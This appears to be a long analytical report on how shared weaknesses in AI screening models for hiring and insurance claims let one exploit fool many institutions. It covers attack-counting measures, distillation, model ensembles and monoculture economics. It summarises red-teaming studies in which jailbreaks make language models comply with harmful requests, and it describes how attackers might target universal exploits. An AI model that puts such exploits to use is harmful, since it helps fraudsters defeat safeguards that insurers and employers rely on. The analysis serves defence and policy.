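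Shared mistakes are probably a better guide to exploits that mislead a model about a candidate's quality, such as a padded list of skills or a cover letter in a style that models favour, than to exploits that give the model orders. If two models overrate the same honest résumés, they may overrate the same dishonest ones for similar reasons. None of the studies of shared mistakes tested this directly.

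### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured shared weaknesses by attacking groups of models. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is based on how few attacks an adversary would need:

*SAR = (smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the models) ÷ (number of models)*

A low SAR means that the models' weaknesses overlap. For a group of four models, it is 0.25 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Suppose an adversary has three attacks that work as follows:

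| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Breaks | – | Breaks | – |
| Second | – | – | Breaks | Breaks |
| Third | – | Breaks | – | Breaks |

The first and third attacks together break all four models, so SAR for the whole group is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Each attack alone breaks half the group, so SAR for half the models is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

This is a set-cover problem. Each attack covers the set of models it breaks, and the task is to cover enough models with as few attacks as possible. Finding the exact answer quickly becomes impractical as the group of models grows, and nobody has a complete list of attacks on real models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use the step-by-step search described earlier, which picks the attack that breaks the most remaining models at each step.

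This shortcut can use too many attacks. If it starts with the second attack in the table, models A and B remain, and no single attack breaks both, so it needs three attacks when two would have been enough. For a group of eight models, even a perfect search at each step could in theory use about three times the true minimum (1 + ln 8 ≈ 3.1). Real searches can also miss attacks, so the published counts are upper limits.

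The first experiments used small models that recognise handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three groups of 20 models. Models in the first group differed only in their random starting values, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third had different designs as well. The third group took the most attacks to break. This supports the case for variety, but the researchers made the models different on purpose, which a buyer choosing among commercial products can't do.

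### Learning from a common teacher

Companies often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This process, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it may pass on weaknesses too. To test this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had one model label 240,000 images of digits and trained the 20 most varied models on those labels. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, although the individual models were hardly any easier to break.

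They then tested two main groups of language models. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained both groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they counted the attacks needed to make the models comply with each of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average per request.

| Group | Share of models to break | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
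|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The models already shared many weaknesses before distillation. About two attacks were enough to break half of the eight models, and slightly more than one was enough to break half of the six. Distillation reduced the number of attacks needed to break every model by 29% in the larger group and 47% in the smaller one. Most of the drop came after the first teacher in the larger group and after the second in the smaller one, so neither teacher consistently had the larger effect.

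Distillation could also reduce these counts by making each model individually weaker. The study counts a model as already broken if it complies with a harmful request without any attack, so training that only weakened the models' refusals would reduce the number of attacks needed. In another group of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while SAR for 85% of the group fell by 15%, which suggests that individual weakness explains only part of the change.

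It is less clear that the common teacher caused the rest. The main comparison is between the same models before and after training, so it can't fully separate the effect of a shared teacher from the effect of giving every model the same kind of extra training. A comparison group in which each model learned from a different teacher would help separate them.

The finding still matters for screening vendors that train small private models, which people trying to cheat can't easily practise on. If a vendor trained its model on verdicts from a popular chatbot, an exploit that works on the chatbot may work on that model too. Two competing vendors could build their models separately and still share weaknesses because both trained on the same chatbot's verdicts.

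The numbers in the table shouldn't be applied to hiring or insurance, however. The models were open ones, and the main attacks relied on access that an ordinary applicant wouldn't have. The attacks were also designed to overcome a model's refusal to help with something harmful, whereas someone exploiting a screening model wants to change its judgement of quality or risk. A model that is good at refusing dangerous requests could still overrate a doctored résumé.

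SAR is also measured one request at a time. An attack that breaks six models on one request may fail on the next, but someone selling an exploit to job applicants needs it to work on many résumés. The fraudster's profit also depends on the chance that any one attempt will succeed, which SAR doesn't measure because it counts the fewest attacks that would be enough.

### What a test of working gatekeepers would need

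No published study seems to measure how exploits transfer between deployed screening products. Such a study would have to test complete products, because document readers, instructions and reasoning settings can change whether a trick works. It would also need vendors' permission and a test environment, so that fake applications didn't waste recruiters' time or take interviews from real people.

The researchers would submit each case with and without the exploit, and repeat both submissions because models can give varying answers. They should include cases just below the cutoff and cases far below it, and test several kinds of exploit separately. Some exploits should come from people who can't see inside any of the products, since most cheats are in that position. The study should record final decisions as well as scores, because a higher score doesn't help a cheat if it is still below the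 cutoff.

For each pair of products, the researchers could then compare how often the same attempt beats both with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose that, of 200 attempts, 60 beat the first product and 50 beat the second. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, about 15 would beat both (200 × 0.30 × 0.25). If 36 beat both, the overlap is 2.4 times what chance would produce. The researchers should also report what share of the successful attempts against each product also beat the other. Here, that is 60% of those that beat the first product and 72% of those that beat the second.

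Jo and colleagues' objection would apply here too. A strong trick may work on two products that have little in common, just as two unrelated models can both get a hard question wrong. The researchers could partly address this by comparing exploits of similar strength and by including products they have good reason to think are very different. To find out whether a shared base model matters, they would also need vendors to disclose, at least in confidence, which model each product uses.

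The study would have to be fairly large. Estimating a success rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 independent attempts, so testing five exploits on ten products would require 20,000 doctored submissions, plus the honest versions for comparison. The computing might be affordable at the prices of the AI reviews and résumé scans described earlier, but getting competing vendors to take part would probably be harder.

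A buyer without that kind of access could start with a simpler check, comparing how the models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers to the same questions, since answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that wrote more differently were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability.

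The check needs only the models' written answers, so a buyer could use it on two products without knowing which models they run on. It won't work on a product that returns only a score. Tieman and Markou did not test whether the check predicts shared exploits.

Any result would also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI systems that write and test software, recommends remeasuring the correlation between models whenever one of them changes. For screening, that means repeating the test after a vendor updates its model, even if the product keeps the same name.

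## Whether using different models limits the damage

An institution that knew how often exploits for one model also work on another could calculate how much protection a mix of models would give. Insurance is a good setting for this calculation because some insurers already share a fraud-detection system and investigators can handle only a limited number of cases at once.

### Claims systems that insurers share

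Insurers in Hong Kong send details of new claims to a shared database, where an AI tool from the French company Shift Technology checks them for signs of fraud. According to the Hong Kong Federation of Insurers' *Insurance Fraud Prevention Claims Database*, the tool alerts the insurers concerned, which then investigate the claims themselves. The federation lists 40 member companies. The database covered motor and medical insurance in 2023 (Hong Kong Insurance Authority, 2023), and the federation's *Monthly Brief* (2025) announced that it would be extended to travel claims that November.

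Singapore has a similar arrangement. The General Insurance Association of Singapore's *Singapore's General Insurance Trade Association Carries out Strategic Expansion* (2023) reports that the association has used Shift Technology's product on behalf of its members since 2017. Shift says there were 25 founding insurers and that its partners include six national or regional associations.

Sharing clearly helps to catch fraud that is spread across several insurers. The Singapore association credits its system with the conviction of a woman who defrauded 12 insurers of about S$30,900. A single insurer might have seen nothing odd in its own share of the fraud. A common database would also make it much easier to catch the fraudster imagined earlier, who files one small false claim with each of 100 insurers.

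The drawback is that if the shared tool misses a false claim, it misses it for every member. There seems to be no public report of anyone exploiting either system this way, and members can still run their own checks. Insurers could also keep pooling their claims data but analyse it with several different models instead of one.

EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though mostly in trials. When it released the results, EIOPA (2026) noted that insurers relied heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. These findings don't show how many insurers use the same model to triage claims. Pressure to cooperate may grow, since Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back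 together* (2026) reports that doctored photos and invented paperwork are now easy to make and that insurers think their defences have fallen behind.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose that 100 insurers use models to triage claims, and that each model has a 20% chance of falling to a new exploit. Every insurer whose model falls sends one case to a shared pool of investigators, who can handle 30 cases. (In Hong Kong each insurer investigates its own alerts, so the shared pool is a simplification.)

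On average, 20 insurers fall. This is true whether they all use one model or each use a different one, because averages add up in the same way however closely the outcomes are linked. What changes is how far the result strays from 20. If *N* is the number of insurers, *p* is each one's chance of falling, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that fall is

*N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]*

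The first part, *N × p × (1 − p)*, is the variance if insurers fall independently. The rest comes from pairs of insurers, since each could fall alongside *N* − 1 others and each pairing adds to the variance in proportion to *r*.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average. For 100 insurers that each have a 20% chance of falling, the standard deviation is 4 when *r* is 0, about 28 when *r* is 0.5, and 40 when *r* is 1. So if the insurers are independent, the number that fall is usually between about 12 and 28. If they are perfectly correlated, it is either 0 or 100.

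Even when *r* is only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 13, more than three times what it would be with independent insurers. Adding insurers doesn't solve this, because only the independent part of the variation averages out in a larger group. With 10,000 insurers and the same *r*, the share that fall would still have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.65 between errors in résumé scores. If exploits overlapped that much, the standard deviation for 100 insurers would be 32.

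The correlation alone doesn't determine how likely the worst case is. *r* can be 0.5 because half of all exploits beat either every model or none, while the other half beat each model independently. In that case, all 100 insurers fail together 10% of the time. But *r* can also be 0.5 because exploits vary smoothly in strength, from some that beat almost no model to some that beat nearly all. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, describe failures this way, using a beta-binomial distribution. The average and variance are the same as in the first case, but all 100 insurers fail together only about 0.5% of the time. To estimate its exposure to a total failure, an insurer also needs to know whether universal exploits exist.

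The 20% in this example reflects the insurers' ignorance of which weaknesses attackers will find, so it can apply even though attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, compared the objection to giving deliberate attacks a probability with an older objection about software faults, which people had once called "systematic" and therefore unsuited to probability. They thought both objections misunderstood where the uncertainty lies.

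### One, four or ten models

Now suppose that insurers divide themselves equally among several models whose weaknesses are unrelated. The investigators are overloaded if more than 30 insurers fall.

| Models | At least one falls | Investigators overloaded | All 100 insurers fall | Average number of cases over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 4% | 9.2 |
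| 4 | 59% | 18% | 0.16% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 0.03% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89% | 12% | 1 in 10 million | 1.6 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.6% | practically never | 0.01 |

Using four models instead of one cuts the chance that every insurer is exploited from 20% to 0.16%. But the chance that investigators are overloaded only drops from 20% to 18%, and the chance that some insurers are exploited almost triples. Even with ten models, investigators are overloaded 12% of the time.

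The overload column shows that adding a model can make overload more likely. With two models, one failure brings in 50 cases, so overload is nearly twice as likely as with a single model. Four models do better than five because investigators can handle one failure in either case (25 or 20 cases) but not two (50 or 40), and two failures are more likely among five models. Whether an extra vendor helps depends on how its market share compares with the capacity to respond. The last column falls steadily because it reflects the size of an overload as well as its likelihood.

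All of this depends on the models having different weaknesses. Suppose one exploit in ten works on either all the models or none. With four models, the chance that an exploit works against all 100 insurers rises from 0.16% to 2.1%, and using ten models only lowers it to 2%. Once there are a few models, almost all the remaining risk of a total failure comes from exploits that work on every model, and adding more models doesn't reduce that risk.

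### When failures have to wait for repair

*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, apparently an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' paper, argues that diversity in computer networks lowers the average loss as well as the risk. Computers that fail together take longer to repair, so the average loss is higher when they all run the same software. Even a firm that doesn't mind risk should therefore want some variety. Diversifying investments, by contrast, reduces risk but usually leaves the average return the same. If using different models worked the same way, only an insurer that dislikes risk would care which row of the table it was in, because 20 insurers fall on average in every row.

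The last column of the table shows the same effect. One shared model leaves an average of 14 cases that nobody can handle in time, compared with 4.3 for four models. If an unhandled case does more harm than a handled one, using four models leads to less total harm on average too.

The published paper considers two software systems and attacks that work on only the first, only the second, or both. Say a firm has 100 computers, attackers target the two systems equally often, and a fifth of the attacks on either system also work on the other. Then 44% of all attacks affect only the first system, 44% only the second, and 11% both. If an attack breaks half of the computers it can reach, the firm loses an average of 28 computers per attack whether it uses one system or divides its computers equally between the two. But dividing them reduces the share of attacks that can reach every computer from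 56% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues proved that when attack rates on the two systems are comparable, any firm that dislikes risk will prefer the mixture. They also showed that the correlation between failures rises as the systems share more vulnerabilities. In the earlier version, they warn that firms that consider only the benefits of compatibility invest too much in uniform software. Insurers that share a claims database could make a similar mistake by crediting the shared model with benefits that come from the shared data.

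### Models trained on the same data

Insurers can't simply order models with unrelated weaknesses, and their data limits what they can build. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake.

If a model trained on one sample of data has a chance *q* of getting a particular case wrong, such as a valid claim, then the chance that *t* models trained on *t* separate samples all get it wrong is *q^t*. With a *q* of 20% and four samples, that chance is 0.16%. A developer can create separate samples by dividing up the data, though each model then has less to learn from. This is still worthwhile in some settings. The best guarantee on how often two models trained on separate halves of the data are both wrong is better than the worst-case error of a single model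 trained on all the data and used twice.

Training several models on the same data helps against only some mistakes. Training usually involves chance, for example in a model's starting values, and a mistake caused by chance may disappear in the next run, but one caused by a gap in the data won't. Suppose that one valid claim in 1,000 involves an unusual type of accident. A sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no example, and every model trained on that sample may then treat such claims as suspicious. Getting that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 claims, and below 0.1% about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case a developer can't avoid needing this much data, however many models it trains. They conclude that running several models on the same data can give "false security".

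They did find one condition under which retraining on the same data provably helps. It applies when a training method, with its random choices held fixed, would give the same answer on a case for almost any sample. If *ρ* is the chance that two samples lead to different answers, then the chance that *k* models are all wrong is at most

*(2q + √ρ)^k*

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples. With a *q* of 5% and a *ρ* of 1%, four models are all wrong at most 0.16% of the time, but this promise fails to cover up to one sample in ten. Such stable methods also need a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data instead, unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

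Products from different vendors are also more likely to fail together if they share a foundation model. Suppose that products built on half of the available foundation models misjudge a certain type of claim 40% of the time, and products built on the other half never do. A product chosen at random then has a 20% chance of misjudging such a claim. Four products built on separately chosen foundation models would all misjudge it 0.16% of the time, compared with 1.28%, or eight times as often, for four products that share one foundation model, even if each vendor adapts the model independently.

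Some early evidence comes from hiring. In an undated, apparently unpublished draft, Krishnan and colleagues used records from eight US firms for 2014 to 2018. They adapted the small Llama 2 model separately to each firm's hiring data, then looked at people who had applied for similar jobs at several of the firms. The eight adapted models often wrongly rejected the same people. Simpler models trained from scratch were about as accurate but didn't show this pattern. An unadapted Llama 2 didn't show it either, but only because its predictions were almost useless. The draft gives no figures for the overlap, and it counts a rejection as wrong if the firm had called the person back, which doesn't mean that person was the best candidate.

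Cohen and colleagues' results concern honest cases that arrive by chance, but a cheat can choose which case to submit. Their main guarantee requires *q*, the chance that a trained model gets a given case wrong, to be below 50%. If training has a 99% chance of producing a model that is wrong at most 5% of the time, *q* is below 50% for at least 88% of cases. A cheat can look for a false claim among the remaining cases, up to 12% of the total, where extra models may give no protection.

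### Several models inside each insurer

If insurers use different models but each relies on only one, an attacker still has to fool only one model at each insurer. An insurer could instead run three models on every claim and combine their answers. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being fooled by an exploit and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. The table compares the possible rules for combining the answers. The models' weaknesses are independent in the middle column. In the next column, half of all exploits fool either all three models or none. Wrong flags are independent throughout.

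| Rule for paying without investigation | Exploit passes, independent weaknesses | Exploit passes, half-shared weaknesses | Honest claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| All three models approve | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three approve | 10.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three approves | 48.8% | 34.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three models to approve a claim gives excellent protection if their weaknesses are independent, but it also fails 14% of honest claims. For an insurer with 10,000 honest claims a year, that means about 1,430 unnecessary investigations, up from 500. The rule could therefore increase investigators' workload, even though it is meant to reduce it. If half of the exploits are shared, the rule gives much less protection but still causes as many unnecessary investigations.

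An institution that flags a claim when any of three models objects could make each model more lenient. To flag only 5% of honest claims overall, it would have to set each model to flag about 1.7%. But a more lenient model is easier to fool. If the chance of fooling each one rose from 20% to 35%, and the models' errors were independent, an exploit would pass all three 4.3% of the time. That is still much lower than the 20% for a single model. It is also a fairer comparison than the 0.8% for three models at their original strictness, because it holds the share of honest claims flagged at 5%.

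As a compromise, the insurer can flag a claim only when at least two of its three models flag it. This majority vote halves the success rate of an independent exploit and cuts wrong flags from 5% to 0.7%, because one model's mistake is no longer enough to flag an honest claim. The insurer still has to pay for all three models.

Averaging the models' scores can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three models score each claim out of 100, a claim needs 60 to pass, and a false claim normally scores 40 on each model. If an exploit raises one model's score to 100, the average reaches 60 and the claim passes, though it would lose a vote two to one. If an exploit instead raises two models' scores to 62, the claim wins the vote but fails on the average, which is about 55. Using the median stops one extreme score from deciding the result, but with three models and a fixed cutoff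 it is equivalent to a majority vote.

The same three models produce very different losses depending on how insurers use them. If a third of the market uses each one, an average of 20 insurers are exploited, and there is a 49% chance that at least a third of them are. If every insurer runs all three and requires unanimous approval, the average is 0.8. The chance that all 100 insurers are exploited is 0.8% in both arrangements, because an exploit has to beat all three models. If every insurer instead uses a majority vote of the three, that chance is 10.4%, because beating any two models is enough. A market in which every insurer uses the same panel is still a monoculture, much like the shared ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan proposed for hiring.

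Insurers could combine the two approaches by choosing different panels. Drawing a model at random for each claim requires only one model run, but it leaves the average chance of success at 20%.

### Screening in stages

Running models one after another can save money because the later models see only some of the claims, but the error rates depend on which claims they see. If a second model checks the claims that the first approved, an independent exploit gets through 4% of the time and 9.8% of honest claims fail. If it checks the claims that the first flagged instead, 0.25% of honest claims fail, but the exploit gets through 36% of the time.

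Stages can also have side effects that testing each one alone would not reveal. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding by Blum, Stangl and Vakilian that applying standard fairness rules separately at each stage of hiring can make the final group less diverse.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies how a series of tests affects the choice between gaming and improving. In the model, a person moves up through levels with harder tests and larger rewards. Each test can promote the person, demote them, or make no decision if it is unsure. For example, when a test estimates a 90% chance that the person is qualified, it promotes them 58% of the time, demotes them 6% of the time and otherwise leaves them where they are.

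Gaming a test takes less effort than real improvement, so it is always the better choice when there is only one test. Over several tests, improvement has an advantage because much of it carries over, although skills fade without practice. Gaming has to be repeated for each test. Huang and colleagues found that honest effort can be the better choice in the long run if each test is only slightly harder than the last. Under other designs, gaming is the better choice, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

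This benefit comes from making people return, not from using different models, since gaming works equally well on every test in the analysis. Requiring return visits suits a bank that raises a customer's credit limit in small steps better than an insurer that sees most claimants once.

### Attackers who choose their target

The calculations so far gave each model a 20% chance of being compromised, regardless of the number of models. That is right only if attackers search each of four models as hard as they would have searched one. If they have the resources for only one search, they must pick one of the four, with a 20% chance of compromising the 25 insurers that use it. The average number of insurers compromised drops from 20 to 5, and the investigators are never overloaded because they can handle 25 cases.

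Using different models therefore reduces the average loss when attackers' effort is limited, but otherwise reduces only how much losses vary. As AI makes searches easier, effort is less likely to limit attackers, and those who can run four searches bring the average loss back to 20.

Market shares matter as much as the number of models. If one model has 70% of insurers and three others have 10% each, an attacker who can run only one search will target the most popular model. The attacker exploits 14 insurers on average, and the investigators are overloaded 20% of the time, as often as if every insurer used the same model. Every model's market share must be 30% or less to rule out an overload from one successful search.

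In Chen and colleagues' model, the rate of attacks on each system also depends on its market share, which limits their case for mixing systems. Suppose that attackers target a popular system four times as often as a rare one, that no attack works on both, and that each attack again breaks half of the computers it can reach. A firm with 100 computers loses an average of 40 per attack if it uses only the popular system, 25 if it uses both equally, and 10 if it uses only the rare one. The firm does best by using only the rare system, which makes its own computers uniform, but this works only while few others do the same.

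Attackers can also look for exploits that work on every model. Suppose that searching for a universal exploit costs three times as much as searching for one that beats a single model, and that each search has a 20% chance of success. If all insurers use the same model, attackers have no reason to pay extra for a universal exploit. If 100 insurers are divided equally among four models, an ordinary search reaches an average of 5 insurers and a universal search reaches 20. That is 6.7 insurers for the price of one ordinary search, so attackers will prefer the universal search. Model weaknesses that seem unrelated today could therefore turn out to be more correlated once insurers start relying on using different models.

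Finally, some models are weaker than others. Suppose the four models have chances of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% of falling to a search, which still average 20%. An attacker who can tell them apart will choose the weakest, and an average of 11 insurers will fall. If all 100 insurers used the strongest model instead, an average of 5 would fall, but there would be a 5% chance of losing all of them at once. Insurers as a group might reasonably accept the higher average with four models, because a single search could then affect at most 25 of them. But insurers choosing only for themselves would all pick the strongest model.

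## Why institutions choose the same model and what regulators can do about it

Each of those insurers bears only part of the risk that its choice of model creates, so they may all buy the same model even when the group would be better off using several. A similar problem can arise even when nobody cheats.

### Two firms and one good algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while two human evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

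Suppose one outstanding candidate is worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and everyone else is worth nothing extra. A human evaluator ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either does not rank them first, it ranks them too low for any firm to hire. The table shows a firm's average gain.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses a human evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
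|---|---|---|
| A human evaluator | 42 | 36 |
| The algorithm | 56 | 40 |

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires first gains 80 on average. The other gains nothing, because either its rival has already hired the outstanding candidate or the algorithm has ranked that candidate far down the list both firms use. With two human evaluators, the firm that hires first gains only 60 on average, but the other gains 24 because it can still find the outstanding candidate if its rival missed them.

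Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both choose it and gain 40 each, though they would gain 42 each if both used human evaluators. The total is highest, at 92, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator, but neither firm wants to be the one with the human evaluator, which gains only 36. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

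With these numbers, the trap exists only if the algorithm finds the outstanding candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Below 75%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its own evaluator. Above 84%, two firms sharing the algorithm hire better than two firms using their own evaluators.

The general result rests on two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list. A firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on a shared one, if both are equally accurate.
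- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though this leaves them both worse off. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses it would then prefer a human evaluator, who ranks candidates independently. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually gains equally from either choice. At that point, it would still gain more if both firms used human evaluators, because its rival would be a weaker competitor. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if they both used human evaluators.

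The conditions don't always hold. According to elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg and Raghavan also identified kinds of ranking for which sharing a model makes no difference.

### How large the loss can be

The 2021 paper did not establish how bad the outcome could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a limit. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They allowed any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, and calculated

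*price of anarchy = highest possible total value of hires ÷ total value in the worst equilibrium*

An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm can gain by changing its ranking while the others keep theirs. They proved that this ratio is at most 2, so firms acting selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total. In the example above, the ratio is 92 ÷ 80, or 1.15.

The proof compares the people firms would hire under the best arrangement with those they hire in equilibrium. If, in equilibrium, firms hiring earlier have already taken people who account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium achieves at least half of that total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching,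 they must already get at least that much in equilibrium.

An example shows why the limit can't be any lower. Suppose there are many firms and only two good candidates, who are almost equal in value. One algorithm always ranks the better of the two first and everyone else at random. Another ranks both near the top, in random order. If all the firms use the second algorithm, they hire both good candidates. But each firm prefers the first because it offers a chance at the better candidate, so they all use it, and the other good candidate almost never gets a job.

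Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like these. The guarantee is only modestly reassuring because it still allows half the value to be lost, although real losses may be much smaller. Overall welfare also doesn't reflect who gets the jobs, so the result can't settle the complaint that the same people are rejected everywhere.

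Neither paper includes anyone who cheats. The factor of two requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. A working exploit puts weak candidates above strong ones, which violates this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues did work out what happens when rankings are biased. If the right order is only guaranteed to be 1 − *δ* times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

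*1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²*

Suppose an exploit puts a cheat above a better candidate 60% of the time. The right order is then two-thirds as likely as the wrong one, and the limit rises to 3.25. If the exploit works 80% of the time, the limit is 17, and if it always works, there is no limit. The actual values may be lower, but these limits show that the reassuring result doesn't hold in a market with effective exploits.

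### Adding people who cheat

Unlike the candidates in either model, a cheat also responds to what institutions buy. Suppose ten insurers each choose between their own claims model and a shared one that would save each of them $100,000 a year. Each insurer that joins makes the shared model a more valuable target, which adds $8,000 a year to the expected fraud losses of every insurer using it, including the newcomer.

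| Insurers sharing the model | Gain for each | Total gain | Change in total when the last one joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $92,000 | $92,000 | +$92,000 |
| 3 | $76,000 | $228,000 | +$60,000 |
| 6 | $52,000 | $312,000 | +$12,000 |
| 7 | $44,000 | $308,000 | −$4,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $200,000 | −$52,000 |

The total is highest when six insurers share the model. The seventh gains $44,000 by joining but costs the other six a combined $48,000. It joins anyway, as do the remaining three, and the group ends up $112,000 a year worse off than if only six had shared the model.

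Insurers acting in their own interest sometimes also do what is best for the group. If each additional insurer using the shared model added less than about $5,260 to everyone's losses, the group would do best with all ten sharing it, and all ten would. Between $5,260 and $10,000, all ten still share it, although the group would do better if fewer did. Above $10,000, some insurers stay out in their own interest, but more join than is best for the group.

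Newcomers can also make a shared model safer by helping to pay for testing and by reporting exploits. If that reduced each user's losses by $3,000 for every insurer that joined, the net increase would be $5,000 and all ten should share the model. So the case for intervening depends on whether each extra customer attracts more cheating than it helps to prevent, which nobody seems to have measured. An insurer can't work out its own risk either, because that risk depends on what everyone else bought, as elmerdata points out about correlated judgments in general.

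Sharing a model can also leave too little money for finding its flaws. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, makes this argument about software. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a flaw that would cost each of ten insurers $20,000. Finding it would prevent $200,000 in losses, but no single insurer would pay for the search. Attackers may need much less money. The bulletin estimates that a full attack on a computer network costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

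### What financial authorities have warned about

Most official warnings about shared AI concern dangers other than correlated exploitability. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, worried that AI traders might take similar positions and worsen a crisis by selling together. It also worried that lenders relying on the same model components might all misjudge the same risk, much as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. Another concern was that one supplier's outage might stop many firms from serving customers.

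The committee's fourth concern was that common AI models with shared security weaknesses could make the whole system vulnerable to attack. It mentioned prompt injection as a way to extract confidential information, but not as a way to get a false claim or loan application approved. It also expected money launderers to try using AI to get around firms' controls.

Trading has received much of the attention since. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was running simulations of AI risks, after the Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. These tests will focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned of a "market meltdown" if AI agents all responded to a signal in the same way, according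 to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In its annual economic report that month, the BIS called for supervisors to have a better view of correlated exposures, herding and possible collusion between algorithms, according to elmerdata.

Herding can cause losses even when nobody cheats and no model is faulty. Selling may be a sensible response to bad news for each trader, but it does damage when falling prices force others to sell too. A shared exploit makes a model give the wrong answer about a particular case, and the loss doesn't depend on how other institutions react. Repairing the model stops the exploit, and pausing trading can interrupt a sell-off, but neither remedy works on the other problem.

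Evidence about how similarly models trade is a poor guide to whether the same attack would fool them. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors who could start a run. Investors controlled by algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to extreme runs. Those controlled by large language models were less prone to runs and behaved in more varied ways. But models that trade differently could still believe the same doctored document.

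In 2026 authorities also began to warn about AI that finds flaws in widely used software. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) describes a growing risk of "correlated failures", because banks depend on the same software and service providers. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning on frontier AI models dated 25 June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against many institutions, so the economics resemble those of exploiting a shared screening model. The defences differ, because a fraudster can submit a misleading claim through the normal form without breaking into any system.

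EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that a European Central Bank paper from November 2026 discusses gatekeeper uses of AI, such as credit scoring and fraud detection, as well as investment. The paper found that firms using the same technology could face shared risks even when they used it for different tasks.

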